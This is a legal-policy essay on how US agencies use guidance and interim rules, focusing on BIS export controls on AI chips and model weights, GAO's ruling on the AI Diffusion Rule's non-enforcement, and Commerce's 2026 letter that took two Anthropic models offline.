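Guidance is supposed to leave a company free to propose something different, but officials often turn such proposals down. Some of the pressure to refuse comes from industry, because an exception gives one company an advantage and its competitors complain. Adam Kushner, who ran EPA's civil enforcement office, told companies that even if they found the agency's penalty policy arbitrary, it was at least equally arbitrary for everyone. A lawyer who represents companies before the FDA said that they complained far more often about reviewers departing from guidance than about reviewers sticking to it.

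Officials also fear accusations of favouritism from Congress, the press and campaign groups. A former senior EPA official said staff might tell a company that it was right but that they could still do nothing for it. Others worry that one exception will lead many companies to ask for the same. According to a former division director at the Medicare agency, career staff thought refusing everyone was fair, and it also spared them meetings full of "hard luck stories".

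Lack of time also leads officials to treat guidance as binding. To grant an exception responsibly, they have to check the company's evidence, which can mean repeating much of the work that went into the guidance. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether a piece of land falls under the Clean Water Act. Its field staff kept using a checklist based on Bush-era guidance after the Obama administration published a draft with a different approach. Senior officials can overrule their staff, but they have little time and don't want to undermine people they depend on. Companies hesitate to go over a reviewer's head when the same reviewer will handle their next product. Many officials also do not distinguish between rules and guidance. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said she constantly had to remind staff that guidance did not bind anyone.

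Officials can be rigid about guidance without planning to evade the law, but Parrillo heard of some cases that looked more deliberate. After the FDA issued a rule on drug labels in 2006, it quickly published about 20 guidance documents on the same subject, which companies knew they would have to follow. Many saw this as a way for career staff to avoid the version that the White House had approved. A former SEC official described staff who pursued a long-term plan for securities regulation through informal documents while political appointees came and went. Parrillo considers such commitment to a policy the most troubling cause of rigidity, because an agency that has closed its mind to alternatives should go through notice and comment. He heard about it less often than about the other causes.

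### Whether agencies use guidance to avoid procedure

The view that agencies deliberately bind people through guidance owes much to a 1992 article by the law professor Robert Anthony. Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, describes a related suspicion from about 2000 that agencies were turning to guidance because rulemaking had become too burdensome, a problem known as ossification.

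Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, ran the first large statistical test of whether agencies use guidance to evade notice-and-comment rulemaking. His data came from a standard review process for guidance that President George W. Bush created by executive order in 2007. Raso could not observe motives, so he looked for three signs of evasion. He checked whether the use of guidance varied with political circumstances, such as how long an agency's leaders had been in office or whether they faced a hostile Congress. He compared the amount of significant guidance with the amount of notice-and-comment rulemaking. He also checked whether agencies used guidance for ideologically important policies. He found none of these signs and concluded that people who want to restrict guidance should first show that abuse is common.

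That result contradicts the strong claim that agencies routinely use guidance in place of rules. It is less reassuring about FAQs, because Raso measured significant guidance, and officials may regard a new FAQ answer as a small clarification even when it changes what an industry does. An average across agencies can also hide heavy use in a few programmes.

The FDA is the agency most likely to use guidance this way. *Policies that Bind?* (Haeder and Yackee 2020) calls guidance the tool of choice in food and drug regulation and reports survey results on 41 FDA policies, 20 made through notice and comment and 21 through guidance. Haeder and Yackee present the results as an illustration and ask for more quantitative research, and a sample from one agency can't support much more than that. The comparison also can't show why the FDA chose guidance for the 21, because it may have used different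 procedures for different kinds of problem. And the FDA often publishes guidance in draft and invites comments, so its practice is weak evidence about an agency that posts an FAQ overnight.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* reports that the number of federal guidance materials grew by 46% between autumn 2020 and summer 2022, from more than 73,000 to almost 110,000. The foundation, which litigates against government regulation, links this growth to President Biden's repeal of the 2019 limits on guidance. The total counts a staff manual and a disguised rule equally, so it doesn't show how many of the documents replaced rules.

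Many guidance documents probably replaced advice as informal as a phone call. In the 2018 *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* to a House committee, Parrillo described a former SEC official who had spent 30 hours a week answering companies' questions by phone. Different callers got different answers, and companies that didn't call got none. General guidance was fairer and took less staff time. Parrillo argued that if Congress made guidance harder to issue, an overstretched agency might stop explaining its policy and decide case by case. A drug company executive told him that he would rather know what the FDA was thinking than "wait twenty years" for a rule.

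The evidence therefore suggests that officials do not usually issue guidance to evade rulemaking, but their motives may be the wrong thing to argue about. Even an honest official has little reason to spend years on a rule when he or she knows that companies will follow an FAQ. Parrillo answers that if such knowledge made guidance unlawful, many and perhaps most agencies could never issue any, and that courts long ago stopped requiring notice and comment for every policy with a substantial impact. This is a good defence of the officials, but it does not help a company that had to obey a policy without ever having a chance to comment on it.

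### Three AI companies

Parrillo's interviews covered device makers but not chip exporters or developers of general-purpose AI models. The predictions for those two groups are inferences from his factors, and the device maker's case applies what he heard about the FDA to AI products. An agency might post an FAQ asking for a costly extra test or document that no regulation mentions.

| | Device maker awaiting FDA clearance | Chip exporter | Model developer that needs no approval |
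|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Needed before any sale | Needed for some chips, buyers and destinations | None |
| Repeated dealings | Often with the same few reviewers | Frequent for chip makers, rare for small resellers | Few, unless it wants something else from the government |
| Staff inclined to comply | Regulatory affairs department | Export compliance teams at large companies | Policy and safety staff at large developers |
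| Risk from one enforcement case | Lost sales and reputation | Severe penalties, but resale through third countries is hard to trace | Easy to identify, but the agency must prove that an existing law covers the conduct |
| Likely effect of the FAQ | Works like a rule | Works like a rule for applicants, much less for those who avoid applying | Ignored if it costs much |

The device maker might sell software that marks possible tumours on medical scans, and its regulatory staff would probably treat the FAQ as a requirement from the day it appeared. Richard Naples, chief regulatory officer of the device maker Becton Dickinson, told Parrillo that he generally followed FDA guidance even in draft. He occasionally asked for an exception on a narrow point, with scientific evidence, and almost never brought a lawyer. A lawyer for device makers' associations said he had seen very little flexibility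 from reviewers. A start-up with one product may have no relationship with the FDA to protect, but it is also least able to pay for a second study. The FAQ would have less force once the product was on the market, although the company would still face inspections and might need clearance for the next version.

Chip exports fall under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A company that has applied for a licence cannot ship while it waits, and a rival may take the order. If BIS used an FAQ to ask applicants for more information about the buyer's data centre, most would supply it even if they thought the regulations did not require it, because disputing one question could delay a large sale.

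An FAQ about whether a company needs a licence at all would influence companies less evenly. The closest parallel among Parrillo's cases is the Clean Water Act, under which a landowner can ask the Army Corps whether the act covers a property or build without asking. Guidance has nearly the force of a rule for owners who ask, but the government has to find the others and prove each case. A large chip maker with many licences pending would probably ask BIS or accept its reading. A small reseller that ships through intermediaries resembles the lenders who, in one former official's words, "hope the agency will never find them".

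A large chip maker might contest an FAQ if it closed a major market, just as the bank would fight for a $100 million business. It would probably go through its trade association before going to court. It might also design a new chip that falls just outside the FAQ's wording. BIS officials would have most of the reasons for rigidity that Parrillo describes, including competing applicants and members of Congress who watch for special favours.

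The model developer has the most freedom. In the enforcement formula, *p* could be high because officials can easily find the few companies that train the largest models, but *q* is close to zero if no statute or regulation requires the test. The developer may also know more about its models than the agency does. Large companies with their own safety experts believed they knew more than OSHA, and some found its guidance frustrating for that reason. An FAQ that described what leading developers already do would get wide compliance but change little. One that asked for an expensive new test would probably fail, and a small team that publishes its model's weights online might never read it.

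Three things could change this prediction. First, the developer might expect Congress to make the test compulsory soon. Antibiotic makers followed FDA guidance on the use of their products in farm animals partly because they anticipated a binding rule. Second, the developer might fear an accusation that its product had harmed its own customers, which is the kind that costs companies more than the fine. Third, it might want a government contract, or a licence to export chips to its own data centres abroad. Parrillo found that companies followed FDA guidance on matters that needed no approval because they would need approval for something else. An agency with no power over model releases could gain influence in the same way if another part of the government controlled something the developer wanted.

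An FAQ that relaxed a duty would work in all three settings, because companies in each would gladly use it. It would not fully protect them from enforcement. An environmental lawyer at a Fortune 100 company estimated that following EPA guidance kept a company safe "98%" of the time. The people the duty protected could ask officials to be stricter in a particular case, but patients and campaign groups are seldom present when a reviewer or licensing officer decides one, and may never learn of the decision.

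## Interim export rules for AI chips and model weights

Most agencies have to choose between a binding rule that may take years and guidance that some companies will ignore. BIS seldom faces this choice because Congress has exempted it from notice and comment, so it can bind exporters on the day it publishes a rule, without showing good cause. Since 2022 BIS has used this power to control the chips that train AI models, and in January 2025 it extended the controls to model weights.

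### What Congress exempted

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the President restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS does most of this work through the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items and state when an exporter needs a licence. One section of the act, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts this work from most of the APA. The exemption covers section 553, which contains notice and comment and the 30-day wait, and sections 701 to 706, which let people sue agencies and judges strike down arbitrary rules.

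A chip maker cannot bring a lawsuit like *Mack Trucks* against BIS for skipping comments on a chip ban, as it could against an ordinary agency. BIS's exemption from the APA also covers its FAQs, so a company cannot use the APA to argue that an FAQ is really a legislative rule.

BIS must still hold a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. ECRA also requires a comment period when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" for new controls, and BIS asked for comments on AI under this provision in 2018. But the act's general powers to require licences do not require a comment period, and BIS cited those powers for its chip rule of January 2026. The President must notify a committee in each house of Congress before changing the export regulations and explain the change, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal statutes. ECRA also does not exempt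 BIS from the CRA.

The label "interim" means less in export control than elsewhere because BIS does not have to justify skipping public comment before issuing a rule. BIS uses the label when it wants comments and may revise the rule, but it can also publish a final rule on the same day without asking for any.

### What a court can still decide

In 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued a pair of rules that moved some firearms, and computer files for printing guns, from State's export controls to Commerce's. A group of states sued, and in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had made Commerce's functions under ECRA in effect unreviewable. The United States can be sued only with its consent. Congress consents to most suits against agencies in section 702 of the APA, but it withdrew that consent in ECRA for Commerce's functions under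 the act.

A company can still argue that officials went beyond the statute altogether, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. Courts hear such claims on the theory that an official with no legal power to act is not acting for the government. The leading export case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). In July 2020 Commerce put Changji, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. Commerce had concluded that the company used forced labour by members of Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and asked for an injunction.

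The judges considered the claim but ruled against Changji. It had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, mandatory prohibition in the statute. ECRA allows controls for foreign policy reasons, and Congress had named human rights among them. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the test just as strict and repeated a description of such claims as a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt. A judge applying this test does not ask whether BIS ignored evidence or explained its decision, so a badly reasoned rule will usually stand.

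Companies can also still bring constitutional claims. Changji argued that Commerce had denied it due process, but it did not rely on that argument for its injunction. Foreign companies with no presence in the United States generally cannot claim due process rights. A model developer could argue that a control on weights restricts speech. The Sixth Circuit accepted in 2000, in a dispute over encryption software, that source code can be protected speech. That precedent may not help much, because people write and read source code but nobody reads billions of weights.

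*Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law about BIS's rules for foreign-made products, adds that a company can contest an enforcement action against it. To do that, the company would first have to break the rule, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The article considers all these challenges relatively unlikely to succeed.

Moloney (2025) worries that recent limits on agency power especially threaten BIS because it relies on broad terms such as "national security". This seems overstated, since the most important of those limits, *Loper Bright*, rests on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to actions under ECRA. Moloney's complaint that Entity List decisions are slow and opaque is stronger, because a company that cannot sue under the APA has few ways to make BIS explain itself.

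### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS released an interim final rule that required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. Parts of it took effect that day and the rest within two weeks. Proposing the rule for public comment first would have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile, so BIS might have been able to show good cause for skipping that step even if it had not been exempt from it.

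The rule covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculated processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gave it a processing performance of 4,992 (624 × 8), and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

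In October 2023, BIS revised the rule, dropping the condition on link speed and introducing a measure called total processing performance (TPP), again with a threshold of 4,800. It added a limit on TPP per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from combining many small, dense chips. The revised rule also covered companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they received the chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS presented the package as closing loopholes, and that the press expected further updates at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new licensing tiers began.

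The 2022 rule took effect within days, but BIS needed about a year to deal with the A800, even though no law required it to take comments first. As in GAO's sample of 16 rules, the time went into work before publication, including getting several departments to agree. BIS also used the year to read comments on the first rule, which it answered in the second. The exemption therefore helped BIS much more in imposing a control than in keeping it up to date.

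After the 2022 rule took effect, BIS used FAQs to explain some points that an ordinary proposal would have led it to explain beforehand. The rule restricted "US persons", including American citizens who work for foreign companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Three weeks after releasing the rule, BIS posted FAQs explaining, among other things, that the restriction did not cover clerical and administrative work. In 2023 it wrote some of its advice on US persons into the regulations. Companies that had stopped lawful work in the meantime received no compensation.

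Exporters also had to adjust to corrections in April 2024 and new controls on memory chips that December. The AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 brought the total to at least five revisions in 27 months.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It had taken effect two days earlier (BIS, 2025). Until then, exporters had needed licences for advanced chips mainly when shipping to China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three groups.

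Buyers in 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain chips with few limits. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained effectively barred. Most other countries faced caps on the number of chips they could import, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre operators that BIS had approved.

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, with a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. BIS exempted open-weight models and closed-weight models less capable than the best open-weight ones. The control also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud companies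 to treat it as a warning sign if a customer based outside a list of trusted countries wanted help training a model covered by the control. The finished weights could easily leave the country, and the cloud company might then share responsibility for an illegal export.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Comments were also due on 15 May, so BIS could not have answered them before the main requirements took effect. It received 67 comments on the rule, which covered the chip trade worldwide.

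On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to formally repeal and replace it. BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, including one on Chinese-made AI chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

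Commerce could have repealed the rule outright that day, since ECRA also exempts repeals from comment. BIS did something similar in September 2025, when a final rule removed most of a Biden-era rule on firearms exports but kept some clarifying edits (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule*, 2025). The AI rule was probably harder to replace because officials had to agree on new controls.

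BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, linked the rule to the promised replacement. The same blog reported that BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

### GAO's decision on the press release

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule under the CRA. If it was, Commerce should have sent it to Congress. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

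GAO first distinguished the planned repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule from the order not to enforce it. Commerce wrote in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO that it had only started the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. GAO knew of no step Commerce had taken towards a repeal, so it found nothing final to review there, but the order to enforcement staff was already in effect.

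The CRA borrows the APA's definition of a rule, which includes far more than legislative rules. It covers any agency statement with future effect that implements policy or describes the agency's practice. The press release met each part of this definition. Commerce issued it under its own powers, even though ECRA formally gives them to the President. It applied to every exporter subject to the rule, concerned future enforcement, and announced a change of policy and an instruction to staff.

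Commerce replied that the press release was not final agency action, citing the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Soundboard*. GAO answered that *Soundboard* concerns when a company may sue, whereas the CRA concerns when Congress may review what an agency has done. GAO does distinguish finished decisions from preliminary ones, and had earlier found that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule because the institute had asked for comments and planned to revise it. Commerce could not point to a draft, comment period or other process that made its order provisional.

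Two of the CRA's three exceptions were easy to rule out. One covers rules aimed at a particular party, so a letter to a single chip maker might have been exempt, but the press release applied to everyone. The other covers an agency's management of its own staff, but Commerce had acted mainly to relieve industry.

The third exception covers agency procedure that does not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce compared its order to two immigration decisions that GAO had accepted under this exception, a 2018 order to prosecute everyone caught crossing the border illegally and the later end of a programme that returned migrants to Mexico. GAO replied that the same underlying law had governed people's rights before and after those decisions, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole regulation, including its licence requirements and licence exceptions. GAO found the order more like a credit union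 regulator's press statement ending a duty to report fee income, a statement it had classed as a rule in January 2026. It also quoted Commerce's prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

The hardest case for GAO to distinguish was its own 2024 decision that the Education Department did not need to send Congress a 12-month policy of sparing student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments. The borrowers still had a legal duty to pay, but GAO itself insisted that the exporters' duties also remained. The cases differ in what people could expect. Interest kept accruing on the loans and the penalties would return on a known date, whereas Commerce had told exporters that the rule would not return at all. That distinction is reasonable, though an agency could probably avoid sending Congress a permanent policy by calling it temporary.

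GAO also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law. A regulation binds until the agency amends it, even if the agency has announced that it opposes the rule. GAO referred to the APA's notice-and-comment procedures, which implies that BIS had to do more than it did. ECRA exempts BIS from those procedures, so BIS needed only to publish an amendment.

The decision did not restore enforcement. GAO cannot give Commerce orders, and the CRA bars courts from reviewing whether agencies comply with it. Congress could have voted to disapprove the non-enforcement policy, but President Trump would probably have vetoed the resolution. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In theory, a later administration could prosecute an export from this period, usually within five years. The exporter would have a good defence because the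 government had publicly said the rule would not apply.

### The licence requirement that went missing

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its data centre in another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide framework in a different section of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing the framework, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

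On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release and 19 days after GAO's decision, BIS confirmed in guidance that exporters still needed the licence (Holland & Knight, 2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their foreign subsidiaries during an 18-month gap, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been one. Any gap must have been shorter than 18 months, because the guidance came less than 17 months after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect and less than 13 months after the press release.

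BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China gives the officials some support. In it, BIS wrote that it was keeping a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers in other countries, which it would not need if exporters did not have to apply for licences for those sales. But a company had to infer the licence requirement from a rule on a different subject, and until then the requirement appeared only in text that Commerce had promised not to enforce. BIS could have removed the doubt in May 2025 by adding a sentence to the press release.

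### The November 2026 rule

BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after promising to. It used another interim final rule, which took effect on publication, with comments due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The repeal ended the control on model weights, but the government can still restrict a developer's exports by writing to the company, as it did to Anthropic in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists what BIS kept, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

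The new part of the rule concerns remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import chips may be able to rent them in a data centre elsewhere. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 Nvidia H200s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

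BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded many American-owned buyers from them. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made contestable claims in the rule about whether some earlier data-centre projects were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend work it thought BIS had cleared, with little chance of challenging BIS's claims in court.

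### The H200 and affiliates rules

The same exemption lets BIS loosen controls immediately. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. Citing ECRA, BIS issued it as a final rule without inviting comments. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. To qualify, an exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders and that it will ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.

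Commenters would probably have questioned the paperwork estimate. BIS expected applicants to file 100 more licence applications a year and spend 28.3 more hours on them in total, or about 17 minutes each, though the new certifications require data on sales, foundry capacity and the buyer's security. BIS also did not have to follow the ten-for-one repeal order, which exempts rules whose main benefit is national security.

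The affiliates rule, an interim final rule that took effect on 29 September 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, according to International Trade Insights (2025). Previously, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could often buy American technology without the licence its parent needed. Exporters now had to trace who owned their customers. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a trade deal, BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* connects the suspension to China's agreement to suspend new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

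On the last day of that year, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The return of the affiliates rule depends on negotiations between the two governments, so an exporter cannot predict it from the comments or the legal arguments.

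### Why immunity from lawsuits did not make the rules last

No court struck down any of these rules. BIS itself abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and suspended the affiliates rule, and ECRA made both steps easy. If an ordinary agency repealed a rule without taking comments, or ignored the evidence behind it, a company or state that preferred the rule could sue. Nobody could bring that case under the APA to save the AI Diffusion Rule, because the ECRA exemption that protected the rule from its opponents also covered the next administration's decision to drop it.

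Taking comments before issuing the AI Diffusion Rule might have produced a better rule, since American allies and chip makers strongly objected to it afterwards, but it would not have made the rule legally harder to remove. The 2022 controls on China were also issued without prior comment, and they have lasted more than four years under two presidents, although the H200 rule loosened them. Those controls had support in both parties, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule restricted friendly countries and came out in the last week of an administration. Political agreement seems to matter more to an export rule's survival than the procedure used to issue it.

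The AI Diffusion Rule failed on predictability too. Take a Malaysian-owned company that wanted to buy a few thousand H100-class chips for its own data centre:

| Date | Whether the seller needed a licence |
|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Normally no |
| 13 January 2025 | Yes, from 15 May, unless an exception applied |
| 13 May 2025 | Yes in law, but BIS would not enforce it |
| 19 November 2026 | Yes, under a new rule that took effect at once |

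A data centre can take years to plan and build, so a company that signed its contracts in the summer of 2025 might still have been waiting for its last chips when the requirement came back. The only allowance was 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

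## Letters and statements to AI developers in 2026

BIS can act faster than by issuing a rule that binds on the day it appears. It can send a single company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce does not publish these letters but has sent them fairly regularly to chip and equipment makers about particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. In June 2026 it sent one to an AI developer and in effect took two models off the market worldwide. The White House used even less formal tools that year. In June the President signed an order asking developers for early access to their models, and in October his task force issued a statement telling them to report incidents.

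### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, after officials learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

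Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and said it disagreed but would comply. It had little choice, because wilful breaches of export controls can lead to prison. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had earlier tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

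Outsiders could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Ten days later Lutnick wrote again and exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version the public had used, stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, tell them about serious bypasses and misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these commitments as an extension of its existing work with the government, while the law firm Steptoe described them as conditions of the model's return. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company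 "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The administration had disclaimed any licensing of AI models on 2 June, which makes "approve" an odd choice of word.

Other developers learned little from the episode about what would satisfy Commerce. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have used a temporary category in its control list to publish the technical features that worried it.

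### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That could justify a letter about China, but it is hard to see how it covers a programmer in Canada. The second was the section of ECRA on "emerging and foundational technologies", which allows interim controls. BIS requested comments on AI under that section in 2018, but that is weak support for a control on two products that were three days old.

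A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. Under the export regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude giving a foreign person in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

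The advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the same conclusion, as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on them for years, and they were still on BIS's website when it wrote to Anthropic. Members of Congress had proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not say which item it meant.

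Commerce could plausibly reply that giving access to a model may amount to giving away part of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that the regulations exclude object code even though engineers can work backwards from it. That comparison is weakened by the fact that distillation is faster and more efficient than working backwards from object code. But a distiller needs answers in bulk, so the risk supports limits on mass querying more than a ban on every foreign user.

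The other reply comes from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who has suggested that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. Users clearly receive the answers, but Commerce had put the licence requirement on the models and had not mentioned their answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

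Harvard Law Review also assumes that Commerce could not have fallen back on the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights because BIS had rescinded it, but GAO had found a month before the letter that the rule was still law. Reviving it would not have helped much because Anthropic was not sending its weights to users. BIS avoided the question in its November 2026 rule on remote access by controlling shipments of chips instead of the rental of computing power.

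### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with some Canadian developers working in Canada, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot regain ground lost while AI is advancing so fast.

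Legion could easily show an injury, but its legal arguments were harder to win. Because ECRA rules out suits under the APA, Legion had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, a strict test that the textile company Changji failed in 2022. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the export statute. If answering a prompt is not an export, that claim is strong and might well have won in an ordinary case, where judges read the statute for themselves. Under the stricter test, Commerce probably needs only a plausible reading of the statute to win.

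Legion also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers. This is the kind of specific prohibition the test requires, but it is in a sanctions statute that Commerce had not cited.

Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, and the case has produced no reported ruling. Courts usually dismiss a lawsuit once the government has dropped the challenged order. Legion could reply that Commerce might send another letter. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the no-fly list after the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Even if that argument succeeded, Legion could not recover what it lost in June, because a suit of this kind can only stop an order.

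Courts are too slow for an order that lasts 18 days. Anthropic had already sued the Pentagon in March 2026 for labelling it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled at the end of August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A judge can suspend an order sooner, but usually not in the few hours Anthropic had before it shut the models down.

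### The order on voluntary review

The White House had been working on a gentler way to review new models. On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the President sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, had phoned the President that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up.

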